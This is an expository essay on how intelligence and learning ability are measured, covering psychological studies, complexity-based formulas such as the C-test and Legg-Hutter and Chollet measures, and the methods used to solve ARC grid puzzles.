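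Suppose the first description is the word "bleen" and the second is a blue dot. Bleen things start out blue, so the object looked blue at first. It still looked blue in 2000, so the prediction that it would turn green was wrong, and the right word is "blue". People took 4.3 seconds on average to answer this question, compared with 1.5 seconds when both descriptions were the word "blue" and they only had to choose a blue dot.

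Other versions kept the same logic but changed the story. In one, the inhabitants of the planet Kyron were *plin* if they stayed children all their lives, *kwef* if they were always adults, *balt* if they grew from children into adults and *pros* if they changed from adults into children. Sternberg ran four experiments with about 25 people in each and compared the time they took with their scores on the reasoning parts of standard intelligence tests. The correlations were −0.69, −0.77, −0.61 and −0.48, so people with higher scores tended to take less time. The steps that involved switching between conceptual systems accounted for most of the relationship, and simpler steps accounted for very little.

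These correlations are high for a laboratory task, but samples of 25 make them imprecise. A measured correlation of −0.48 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.74. Familiar puzzles also predicted test scores about as well as the new concepts did. In *Unities in Inductive Reasoning* (1983), Sternberg and Michael Gardner timed 24 Yale students on ordinary analogies, series and classifications, and found a median correlation of −0.64 with reasoning tests, compared with −0.65 for the four experiments with new concepts. But the ordinary puzzles had an advantage because they closely resembled the reasoning tests, while the questions about grue and Kyron looked quite different.

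Sternberg also told participants what the new words meant. His tasks therefore measured manipulation more than the acquisition that the blocks require.

The questions could have been hard because the events were unfamiliar or because the names were. In *Conceptual and lexical determinants of nonentrenched thinking*, Tetewsky and Sternberg (1986) separated the two by combining familiar and unfamiliar events with familiar and unfamiliar names. The difficulty came mainly from mismatches, in which a familiar name referred to an unfamiliar event or an unfamiliar name to a familiar one, rather than from unfamiliar names for unfamiliar events. Tetewsky and Sternberg suggested that old associations interfere with new ones. A test that reuses ordinary words may therefore measure how well people suppress what they know as well as how well they learn, which is a reason to prefer words like *mur*.

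### Whether learning goes with intelligence

Sternberg's proposal fit poorly with a result published 35 years earlier. Herbert Woodrow had students practise simple tasks, such as adding numbers and solving anagrams, over several weeks, and measured how much they improved. If intelligence is the ability to learn, the more intelligent students should have improved more. In *The Ability to Learn* (1946), Woodrow reported that gains from practice barely correlated with intelligence scores. Gains on one task also poorly predicted gains on another, so there was little sign of a general ability to learn.

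Part of the explanation may be statistical. A gain is the difference between two scores, and it contains the measurement error of both. Suppose that the scores before and after practice each have a reliability of 0.9, which means that 90% of the variation between people is real, and that the two sets of scores correlate at 0.8. If they are equally spread out, the reliability of the gains is

(0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5

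Half of the measured variation in improvement is then noise. If people's real gains correlated 0.4 with intelligence, a researcher would observe a correlation of only 0.4 × √0.5, or about 0.28, even with a perfect intelligence test. Lee Cronbach and Lita Furby, in *How We Should Measure "Change": Or Should We?* (1970), advised researchers to avoid gain scores for most purposes. But noise only shrinks a correlation, so it can't fully account for one close to zero unless the real one was small too. Able students may also start closer to the best possible performance and have less room to improve.

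Another explanation is that Woodrow's tasks were too simple, since getting faster at sums involves little new learning. Ben Williams and Stacey Pearlberg used a harder task in *Learning of Three-Term Contingencies Correlates with Raven Scores, but Not with Measures of Cognitive Processing* (2006). Participants had to learn which word each of three keys produced when a certain word was on the screen. When a different word was on the screen, the same keys produced different results. People who learned these combinations well tended to do well on Raven's matrices, a standard test of fluid intelligence. Performance on simpler memory tasks, such as learning pairs of words, showed no such relationship.

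People might do well at both because they can hold more in mind at once. Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues tested this possibility with 169 adolescents in *Associative Learning Predicts Intelligence Above and Beyond Working Memory and Processing Speed* (2009). They found that learning still helped to predict intelligence after they had allowed for working memory and processing speed. These studies scored how much people learned and avoided the problem of subtracting one score from another. They support a link between intelligence and learning complicated new material, but Woodrow's finding is still evidence against equating intelligence with every kind of improvement.

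*Dynamic testing* makes teaching part of the test. It draws heavily on the work of Vygotsky, who thought that what children can do with help reveals more about their prospects than what they can do alone. Some testers give a test, teach the skills it requires and then test again. Others offer a fixed series of hints and count how many a child needs. A child stuck on ★ might first hear "look at what happens when the left-hand number is 0", then "how much bigger is the result than the right-hand number?" Of two children who both fail without help, one may need one hint and the other five.

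Sternberg, Elena Grigorenko and colleagues used the first method in *Assessing Intellectual Potential in Rural Tanzanian School Children* (2002). After less than an hour of teaching, children improved on reasoning tasks such as sorting and a game of twenty questions. Their scores before the teaching only weakly predicted their scores afterwards, whereas children who took the tests twice without teaching mostly kept the same rank. For children with little experience of such tests, a single score evidently did not capture something that a short lesson brought out.

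Dynamic tests can predict later achievement better than ordinary tests, depending on how testers use them. Erin Caffrey, Douglas Fuchs and Lynn Fuchs reviewed 24 studies in *The Predictive Validity of Dynamic Assessment* (2008). The tests predicted achievement better for students with disabilities than for other students, and better when every child received the same help than when testers adapted the help to each child's answers. Adapting the help may be better teaching, but it makes the scores harder to compare.

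## Can learning ability be written as a formula?

A child who needs five hints to solve ★ has probably had more help than a child who needs one, unless that one hint gave nearly everything away. To compare the two fairly, a tester would need a common unit for how much there was to learn, how much each child already knew, and how much each hint added. Several researchers have proposed measuring these in bits and have used bits to write formulas for intelligence.

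### The shortest program

Feldman measured how complicated a concept is by the shortest formula for it. *Kolmogorov complexity* extends this idea to anything a computer can output. It is the length of the shortest program that produces some data:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Here x is the data, p is a program, ℓ(p) is its length in bits, and U is the machine or programming language that runs it. The formula gives the length of the shortest program that outputs x.

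The Python program print("10"*500) is only 15 characters long but outputs 1,000 alternating digits. A record of 1,000 coin tosses, written as 0s and 1s, also has 1,000 digits, but almost certainly no short program can output it, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. The full table of ★ for numbers from 0 to 9 has 100 entries, but a short program can output it because every entry follows from 2a + b.

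A variant called *conditional complexity* is the length of the shortest program that turns x into y. It is close to zero if x contains y, and close to the full complexity of y if x is irrelevant. In principle, the difference between the full and conditional complexity of y measures, in bits, how much x helps as a hint.

Complexity depends on the programming language, just as Feldman's lengths depended on which logical words he allowed. But a program written in one language will run in another if a translator is included, and the translator's length is the same for every program. Switching languages therefore changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. This hardly matters for a string of a trillion digits, but for a rule as short as 2a + b, the translator could be much longer than the rule.

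Nobody can calculate K in general, either. To be sure a program is the shortest, one would have to know what every shorter program outputs. Some of those run for a very long time, and no general method can tell which will ever stop. Researchers can find a program and conclude that K is at most its length, but they usually can't show that no shorter program exists.

### Letter series with calculated difficulty

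José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado got round this problem in 1998 with the *C-test* (the C stands for comprehension). As in part of an ordinary intelligence test, people have to continue a series of letters, but a computer calculates how hard each series is. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) gives three examples. The table adds a rule that leads to each answer.

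| Difficulty | Series | Next letter | A rule that gives this letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m | Move forward three letters each time |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g | Alternate between a, z, y, x and a, c, e, g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d | Write growing blocks: cab, dbcc, ecddd |

The difficulty is a quantity that the computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed, which adds running time to length:

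Kt(x) = min { ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p) : U(p) = x }

The new symbol t(p) is the number of steps the program takes. Because of the logarithm, doubling the running time adds only one bit. Including time makes the quantity computable. To find out whether a series has a difficulty of 14 or less, a computer can run every 10-bit program for 16 steps, every 9-bit program for 32 steps, and so on. The step limits stop any program that would otherwise run forever, so the search always ends.

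★ has infinitely many rival rules. The C-test also deals with these, by including a series only if its simplest rule is clearly simpler than any rule that predicts a different next letter. The series a, b, b, c, c fails this requirement because "write the nth letter n times" predicts another c, "write a once and every later letter twice" predicts d, and the two rules are about equally long.

Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, gives the score as

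I(π) = Σₕ hᵉ × (1/N) × Σᵢ Hit(π, xᵢₕ)

π is the person or system taking the test. The difficulty h runs from 1 to a maximum H, and there are N series at each difficulty. Hit is 1 if π continues the ith series of difficulty h correctly, and 0 otherwise. The exponent e sets how much extra weight harder series get, and when e is 0 all difficulties count equally.

The choice of e can decide who gets the higher score. Suppose one person gets 100%, 50% and 10% of the series right at difficulties 9, 12 and 14, and another gets 60%, 50% and 40%. With e = 0, the first person wins by 1.6 to 1.5. With e = 1, the second wins by 17 to 16.4. Even after calculating the difficulty of each question, we still have to decide how much a hard question should be worth.

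People's scores on the C-test correlated highly with their scores on a conventional intelligence test. But researchers later showed that fairly simple specialised programs could do reasonably well on some typical intelligence tests. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded that the C-test perhaps covered only part of intelligence.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) revives the idea in a form designed for language models, replacing the simple machine that ran the programs with a small language model. A "program" is now an English phrase, and its length depends on the probability the model assigns to it. Less probable phrases count as longer, so a phrase with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a length of 10 bits. The series can now draw on general knowledge. For example, the rule for "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro" is "Mediterranean countries clockwise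 from Italy".

Twelve models took a test of 51 such series and usually did worse on those with higher calculated difficulty (correlation −0.79). Leaving running time out of the formula barely changed the correlation (−0.78). A weak model can rate the difficulty of series that a much stronger one fails, because the test's generator starts from the rule and the model only has to confirm that a hint leads to the answer. The estimated success rate of the strongest system tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell below a third at a difficulty of 190 bits, and the hardest series was rated at 380.

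But few series were that hard, and the ratings depended on the model that produced them. A smaller model from the same family could confirm answers to only 32 series and generally rated them harder. Knowing the Mediterranean coastline is also crystallised ability, so the new test measures knowledge and reasoning together. *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, presents another recent test based on the mathematics of compression. Hernández-Orallo criticised that test for using mostly strings of 0s and 1s and for not ruling out rival continuations.

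### Reward in every possible environment

A letter series doesn't respond to anything the test-taker does. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter noted this criticism of the C-test in their survey *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), and proposed a measure for systems that act. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they described intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and made this precise:

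Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

π is now an *agent*, a system that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. μ is an environment, which could be a maze, a game or a series to predict. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward can't exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 more bits to describe counts 1,024 times less.

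The formula has no term for learning, but agents need to learn because nobody tells them which environment they are in. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent can go up or down and earns a reward only when its action differs from its previous one. The available reward halves at every step, so an agent that takes ten steps to notice the pattern has missed more than 99.9% of the total.

Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. Chess takes many bits to describe, so it has little weight, and Deep Blue can't do anything else. Legg and Hutter ranked it below a crude learner that records which actions have earned rewards after each observation and usually repeats the best one. Chollet reached a similar conclusion about Deep Blue for different reasons, but his objection to skill supplied through built-in knowledge or training data also applies to universal intelligence. A large enough table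 of stored actions can bring an agent as close as one likes to the maximum score, because the early rewards in the simplest environments make up most of the total. The formula doesn't reduce an agent's score when its designer supplied the table.

A theoretical agent called AIXI would get the highest possible score. It considers every environment consistent with its experience and gives more weight to simpler ones. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to calculate K. Legg and Veness (2011) pointed out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that, for the same reason, a practical test would need an approximation.

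An approximation would still depend on the choice of programming language, much more than K itself does. If switching languages makes one environment's program 20 bits shorter, K falls by 20, but the environment's weight rises about a millionfold. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an extreme example. A language can be designed to put 99.9% of the weight on a single environment, where one particular first action brings the maximum reward forever and any other brings nothing. Every agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action.

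Leike and Hutter proved that for any behaviour a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, there is a language in which it scores as close to the maximum as one likes. An AIXI designed for one language can score close to zero in another. They concluded that the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, is entirely subjective.

Leike and Hutter accepted that these languages are contrived, and no sensible tester would choose one. But it is hard to define what makes a language natural for this purpose. One attempt used the lengths of the translators between languages to look for a neutral average over all of them, but no such average exists. Another option is to allow only languages with a short translator to some standard language, but then someone has to choose the standard. A tester could instead pick a few ordinary programming languages and check whether agents keep the same ranking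 in each. That would not produce an absolute scale, but it would show whether a particular comparison depends on the language.

Hernández-Orallo also objected to giving simple environments so much weight. Most people would expect a test of intelligence to give hard problems at least as much weight as easy ones. A complicated environment can also be easy. Legg and Hutter themselves described one that is too complicated to predict but gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. The C-test avoids this mismatch between complexity and difficulty because the rule that generates a letter series is also the solution.

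### Difficulty divided by information

Unlike the other two, Chollet's formula accounts for what a system knew before the test:

I = average over T of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

T is a task from a chosen scope, such as the tasks people can learn. θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value the tester places on reaching that level. C is a *curriculum*, one possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula that bring the system up to θ, so a system that succeeds half the time gets about half the credit.

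The other three quantities are fractions of the length of the *solution*, the shortest program that performs the task at level θ:

- GD, the *generalisation difficulty*, is the fraction that someone would still have to supply if they already had the system as it was before training and the shortest program that does best on the training examples.
- P, the priors, is the fraction of the solution that the system already contains before training.
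- E, the experience, is the useful new information that the system receives during training, added up over every step.

Suppose the solution is 100 bits long and 60 of those bits can't be recovered from the best training program and the starting system. The generalisation difficulty is then 0.6. The table compares two learners that both solve the task.

| | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
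| Generalisation difficulty (GD) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Priors (P) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Experience (E) | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Priors plus experience | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| GD / (P + E) | 2 | 0.4 |

If ω and θ are both 1 and the learners always succeed, the fast learner scores five times as high. The slow learner's experience can exceed 1 because information counts again each time it is still new to the learner. For example, the slow learner might see the same 40 bits three times before retaining them. A fast learner isn't penalized for seeing repetitions of something it already knows. Irrelevant knowledge also barely lowers the score, so a system that has memorized an encyclopedia isn't at a disadvantage on ★.

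Relevant knowledge lowers the score both by increasing P and by reducing GD, since it leaves less of the solution for the system to supply. If a developer builds in 90 of the 100 bits, GD can be at most about 0.1, and the ratio can't be much above 0.1 however little training the system needs. Developers therefore can't get a high score by building in most of the solution.

Because it accounts for generalisation difficulty, Chollet's measure gives credit for preparing for situations in which the simplest explanation of past examples fails. In his example, a system learns to label points on a line. In training, it sees that the point −0.75 is "false" and the point 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if the number is above 0", but the test includes −0.1, which is "true". A system that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would get this right, although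 its program is longer.

If 2a + b is the shortest rule that fits the three examples of ★, however, it is also the solution, so the generalisation difficulty is zero. The score is then zero too, even for a child who worked out the rule unaided. The same would be true of every series in the C-test, which includes only series whose simplest rule gives the right answer. Chollet accepted the general point, writing that a system that only finds the simplest program fitting its data could do well only on tasks with no generalisation difficulty. But many people would count working out ★ as learning, even though it scores zero under the formula.

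Nobody has calculated a score for a real system with this formula. All three fractions depend on Kolmogorov complexity, and the priors of a large language model are especially hard to measure because one would have to find the shortest program that turns the model's billions of numbers into a solution. Hernández-Orallo's method suggests a rough upper limit, because the probability a model assigns to a correct description of the rule shows how many bits are needed to pick it out with the model. But a different description might need fewer bits, and outsiders can get these probabilities for only some models.

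Chollet acknowledged that measuring priors fully would be impractical. He recommended comparing only systems with similar priors, which a person and a language model don't have. He presented the formula as a useful guide rather than the one true definition of intelligence. It led to practical advice, such as using tasks that developers haven't seen and limiting the training examples.

ARC follows much of this advice, but according to Hernández-Orallo it doesn't use the formula. People designed most of the puzzles by hand, and the organisers judged their difficulty by how well people did. An ARC score therefore isn't an estimate of Chollet's I. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Appealing to the formula doesn't answer that criticism, because the formula is only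 informally linked to the puzzles.

### Why every measure needs assumptions

The *no-free-lunch theorems* explain why none of these researchers could find a measure free of assumptions. Suppose a learner has to say whether a★b is odd or even for each of the 100 pairs of numbers from 0 to 9, and has seen 99 of the answers. If ★ could be any table, then for every table whose last answer is "odd", there is another that differs only in having "even" there, so whatever the learner says is right in half of the tables. The mathematician David Wolpert proved in 1996 that, averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems of this kind, every learner gets 50% on the cases it hasn't seen, the same as random guessing.

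*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that a general-purpose learner is possible despite Wolpert's result, which some researchers take to rule one out. Its reason is that nearly all the problems in Wolpert's average have no pattern to learn. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be shortened by even 11 bits, whereas real data usually compress well. The researchers found that networks designed for images could also learn from tables of data on subjects such as airline delays. GPT-3, an early language model, strongly favoured simple number sequences over complicated ones, and even untrained models had the same bias. One learner can therefore do well on many real problems if it favours simple patterns.

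A formula for intelligence has to specify which problems count, and this partly determines which learners look intelligent. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simpler environments, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their focus on decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. The success of simple patterns in real data gives the principle some support, but it doesn't support the much more specific assumption that an environment's weight should halve for each extra bit needed to describe it.

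Chollet concluded from the theorems that a universal scale is a mistake, and that tests should use the range of tasks that matter to people. Human learning ability is specialised. People are good at finding their way around in two dimensions, worse in three and practically helpless in four. A machine that learned four-dimensional puzzles easily would get little credit on a human scale. Chollet accepted this because he wanted to compare machines with people. His scale is reasonable for that purpose, but it measures humanlike learning rather than learning in general.

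### Choosing which resource to count

Testers can't measure prior knowledge and experience in bits, so they count what they can observe, such as examples, actions, computing time or money. Different measures can favour different learners. Suppose a person, a search program and a language model all discover a rule somewhat harder than ★ by choosing pairs of numbers and seeing the results. The table uses invented figures to show how their ranking can change with the measure.

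| Solver | Pairs tried | Time | Cost | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5 | 2 minutes | 50 cents | 2.4 kilojoules |
| Search program | 3 | 1 hour | 1 cent | 180 kilojoules |
| Language model | 8 | 20 seconds | 5 cents | 20 kilojoules |

The language model is the fastest, and the person, whose brain runs on about 20 watts, uses the least energy. The search program costs the least. It also needs the fewest pairs, because it tests an enormous number of formulas against each result. A test that counted only examples or actions would rank this program first.

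Which resource matters most depends on the use. Chollet suggested counting computation where data are plentiful but computing is expensive, and time where a system has to respond quickly. He also mentioned risk, because an animal that learns by trying unfamiliar things may come to harm. A robot learning to drive on public roads faces the same risk, and avoiding one mistake there could justify any amount of computing. Mistakes do almost no harm when a program learns a video game in simulation.

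A tester who wants a single score has to decide how to weigh one resource against another. In Levin's formula, doubling the computation counts as much as one extra bit of description. On equally fast computers, the search program's hour would then count as less than eight bits more than the language model's 20 seconds. If the tester counted seconds directly, the hour would count 180 times as much as the 20 seconds. Measuring every resource in money puts them all on one scale, but prices change. If a company halves the price of a model, the model becomes twice as efficient by this measure without having changed.

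The required skill level can also reverse a ranking. One learner may need 3 examples to reach 80% accuracy and 100 to reach 90%, while another needs 10 and 20. The first learner is more efficient if the pass mark is 80%, but the second is more efficient if it is 90%. Chollet therefore recommended fixing the level in advance and choosing one that every system in the comparison can reach.

Testers also have to decide when to start counting. The table leaves out the language model's training, which may have taken months and cost many millions of dollars. Training adds little to each question if it is divided among the billions that a popular model answers, but it would dwarf every other figure if it were all counted toward a single puzzle. The person's education raises the same problem on a smaller scale, as does the work of whoever wrote the search program and chose which formulas it would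 try.

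## How do ARC's grid puzzles work, and how were they solved?

Each ARC puzzle gives only a few solved pairs of coloured grids, an input and an output, that all follow one unstated rule. The solver has to produce the output for a new input. *ARC Prize 2025* reports a median of three solved pairs per puzzle. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver gets two attempts at each new input, and an attempt is correct only if the grid has the right size and every cell has the right colour.

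Chollet published 800 of these puzzles in 2019 and kept 100 more private. The organisers now call this collection ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with harder puzzles in the same format. It has 120 puzzles in its semi-private set and 120 in its private set.

### A puzzle from the public training set

The puzzle with the code 007bbfb7 has five solved pairs. The diagram shows one of them, with Y for yellow and dots for black.

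```
Input      Output

Y . Y      Y . Y . . . Y . Y
. . .      . . . . . . . . .
. Y .      . Y . . . . . Y .
           . . . . . . . . .
           . . . . . . . . .
           . . . . . . . . .
           . . . Y . Y . . .
           . . . . . . . . .
           . . . . Y . . . .
```

The output is three times as wide and three times as tall as the input, so it divides into nine blocks laid out like the input's nine cells. Each block in the position of a yellow cell contains a copy of the input, and the other blocks are black. The remaining four pairs have different patterns and colours but follow the same rule. The test input has six orange cells, so the right answer has six copies of the input and 36 orange cells.

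Solving this requires recognising shapes and positions, but no language or numerals. There are 10⁸¹ ways to colour a 9 × 9 grid, so guessing is hopeless. The second attempt helps mainly when two rules fit the examples, as can happen with ★, because the solver can then submit one answer for each rule.

### Searching through hand-written operations

The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, solved 20% of the private puzzles by searching for programs. A programmer first writes a set of grid operations, such as cropping, mirroring and enlarging. The search applies every operation to the example inputs, then every operation to each of the results, and so on for a few rounds. If some combination turns all the example inputs into the right outputs, the system runs it on the test input.

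Three operations are enough to solve the yellow puzzle. The first enlarges the input so that each cell becomes a 3 × 3 block. The second arranges nine copies of the original input in a square. The third keeps only the cells that are yellow in both results. A search will find this rule quickly if it has these operations, but may never find it otherwise. Longer rules are also much harder to find, because 100 operations give a million sequences of three steps, and each further step multiplies that number by 100.

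A system of this kind learns each rule as a program that a person can read, and it needs no training beforehand. But the programmer can study the public puzzles and write operations to suit them, which may put much of the solution in the system from the start. Chollet's formula would count those operations as priors.

Chollet and colleagues later pooled the entries from 2020 and found that 49% of the private puzzles had been solved by at least one team, mostly with variations of brute-force search. A method that the benchmark's designers did not regard as intelligent could therefore solve nearly half of the puzzles. The best single solver did less well, reaching only about 34% on ARC-AGI-1 by early 2024, even though developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold.

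### Changing the weights during the test

The record score rose sharply in the 2024 contest, mainly because of *test-time training*. Training a neural network adjusts numbers called *weights*, which developers normally leave fixed afterward. In test-time training, the system keeps adjusting its weights, using the solved pairs in the puzzle it is trying to solve.

Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, describe how the winning team, the ARChitects, solved ARC puzzles. The team first trained a language model to write grids as text. For each test puzzle, the system then trained the model again on that puzzle's examples. It built possible answers piece by piece, dropping any whose probability fell below a cut-off, and ranked the rest by the probability the model assigned them when the puzzle was rotated or reflected.

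That last step works because a puzzle stays consistent when the whole of it is turned on its side. If the rule was that objects fall downwards, they now fall to the left in every pair. A correct answer should still look right from any side, but a wrong one may look right from only one.

Three or four examples are very few for training a network, so these systems make more. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues, who tested a similar method, hid one solved pair at a time and trained the model to predict it from the others. The yellow puzzle has five pairs, so it gives five practice puzzles. Each has eight versions, counting rotations and reflections, which makes 40, and swapping the colours gives thousands more.

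The ARChitects scored 53.5% on the private set of ARC-AGI-1. MindsAI reached 55.5% with a related approach but could not win a prize because it did not publish its code. In both systems, the model first learned how grids and common rules behave, and then its weights were changed during the test to fit one particular rule. A program found by search can be read as a statement of the rule, but these weight changes can't, so it is harder to tell whether the model found the rule the puzzle's author intended.

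### Reasoning in text

In December 2024, shortly after that contest, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored even higher without changing its weights during the test. It worked through each puzzle in writing, so what it learned about the puzzle was stored in that text and was lost when the text was discarded.

An early version of o3 scored 76% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated cost of $200 per puzzle, according to Chollet and colleagues. With far more computation, it scored 88% at about $20,000 per puzzle, roughly 100 times the cost. The version OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting.

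Much of that expense may have been unnecessary. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that two later Google models solved the same ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro with 96 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and Gemini 3 Deep Think with 138,000. The length of a model's reasoning is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is, although extra checking may make a model more reliable across a whole test.

### A harder version, and the people who took it

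Chollet and his colleagues began work on ARC-AGI-2 in 2021, partly to make brute-force search less useful. Many puzzles in the first version depended on a single idea, such as "objects fall down", but those in the second usually combine several. In puzzle 898e7135, for example, a solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each one into the hole of the same shape. In cbebaa4b, the solver joins up a series of objects, and the position and direction of each depend on where the previous ones went, so the solver has to work through them in order.

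None of the three methods coped. The table gives Chollet and colleagues' scores from May 2025 on the two semi-private sets.

| System | Where it works out a puzzle's rule | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icecuber, the 2020 winner | In a written program | 17% | 1.6% |
| The ARChitects, 2024 | In weights changed during the test | 56% | 2.5% |
| o3, medium setting | In reasoning text | 53% | 3% |

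The organisers treat anything below 5% on ARC-AGI-2 as noise, so the differences in the last column mean nothing.

People also found the new puzzles harder, but not to the same degree. Between November 2024 and May 2025, 407 volunteers tried candidate puzzles in a conference room. They received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. Successful attempts took a median of 2.2 minutes, whereas people could often solve ARC-AGI-1 puzzles almost at once. The two people who had tested the ARC-AGI-1 private set scored 97% and 98%.

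ARC Prize describes every puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 as solvable by people, which is true but partly a result of selection. The organisers gave each puzzle to between two and ten people and kept it only if at least two of them solved it. Of all attempts at individual test inputs, 66% succeeded, while the average success rate per puzzle was 75%. A score of 100% therefore represents what a group of people can do together, and a typical volunteer working alone would probably get between two thirds and three quarters. The pay may also have affected these figures, since volunteers had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each success, which gave them a reason to give up early on a hard puzzle.

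Neither the volunteers' occupations nor their experience of programming, mathematics or puzzles made a clear difference to how well they did. This is some evidence that the puzzles don't depend on specialised knowledge, although self-reported experience is a rough measure.

### Revising a program until it fits

During 2025, developers combined the first and third methods by having a language model write the programs and a computer check them. In the simplest version, which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had tried the year before, the model writes many Python programs, and only those that reproduce the solved pairs are kept. A *refinement loop* also shows the model what went wrong in the failed programs, prompts it for a better one and repeats the process.

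Suppose a model's first program for the yellow puzzle fills all nine blocks with copies of the input. The computer runs it and reports that six of the blocks should have been black. Those blocks are in the same positions as the input's black cells, so the model may then add a condition that leaves them black. The corrected rule is one line of Python, np.kron(x > 0, x), where x is the input grid and black counts as 0.

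Jeremy Berman's system used xAI's Grok-4 to write a population of candidate rules in English, then developed the most promising ones. Eric Pang's system wrote its rules in Python and built up a library of useful functions. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists Berman's system at 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, and Pang's at 77.1% and 26%. Both systems keep the model's weights fixed and record what they learn in a written rule. Pang's can also save what it learns on one puzzle in its library and use it on another, which the other systems described so far don't do during a test.

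The company Poetiq built software that raised the score of a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* explains that the software has the model write code for a puzzle, runs the code, checks the result and fixes errors, and then combines several independent runs. On ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% alone at 81 cents per puzzle, and 54% with Poetiq's software at $31 per puzzle, about 38 times the price.

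The loop works well on ARC because the solved pairs provide an exact check. But Nguyen and Trinh point out that a program can reproduce every solved pair and still be wrong on the test input, as with the rival rule for ★.

### NVARC and the value of practice puzzles

Entries to the official contest have to be much cheaper. They run without internet access, so they can't use a company's large models. The 2025 winner was NVARC, a team made up of NVIDIA researchers Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget. It scored 24.03% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2 at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle.

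NVARC followed the ARChitects' design but trained its model on far more examples. There were 3.26 million, many of them variations on artificial puzzles. The model had about four billion weights, which is small by current standards. Most of its learning took place before the test. During the test, the system trained a small set of additional weights for each puzzle instead of adjusting the whole model.

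Training a model on more artificial puzzles doesn't always help. Nguyen and Trinh wrote a program that generated 12,000 rules and 95,993 puzzles, and checked that simple tricks, such as copying one of the example outputs, would not solve them. Training NVARC's model further on 1,920 real puzzles raised its average score from 28.96% to 31.72%, and no version trained on the artificial puzzles did better. One likely reason is that the artificial puzzles did not look much like ARC's. The output was the same size as the input in only 10% of their pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set. The model had also already trained on many artificial puzzles, so another 96,000 may have added little.

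### Learning from almost nothing but the puzzles

Scores like NVARC's don't show how much a system learned from a puzzle's few examples and how much it relied on prior knowledge. Some researchers have therefore built systems with very little prior knowledge.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, starts each puzzle with a network of only 76,000 random weights and trains it on no other puzzles. It gradually adjusts the network to reproduce the puzzle's grids from as little information as possible, which minimizes description length without searching for a short program. A cell with ten possible colours takes about 3.3 bits to record, so writing out the five outputs of the yellow puzzle cell by cell would take about 1,345 bits. A network that has captured the rule needs far fewer because it can produce all five outputs from their inputs. The same network also fills in the missing test output,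 which is CompressARC's answer.

CompressARC takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a graphics card made for home computers. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, the same percentage as the 2020 winner got on the private set, and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. It has no stored knowledge and learns only by changing its weights during the test, though its designers built some assumptions into the network's structure, which treats rotated and recoloured grids alike.

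The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, is larger, with seven million weights, but still very small compared with a language model. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, both stored as numbers. It updates the notes several times, uses them to improve the draft, and repeats this process up to 16 times. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. What it learns is stored in its weights and comes from ARC puzzles rather than text. The repeated drafts serve a purpose rather like that of a reasoning model's written steps.

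Other small systems do about as well with more ordinary designs. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch for an hour and a half on a single graphics card. The network learned from the training puzzles and the solved pairs of the test puzzles together, with a label for each puzzle so it could tell the rules apart. The 67 cents covered the whole test, whereas the early version of o3 cost at least $200 per puzzle. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2026) treated the grids as pictures and used a network designed for images. The network learned only from ARC data, with further training during the test, and reached 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1.

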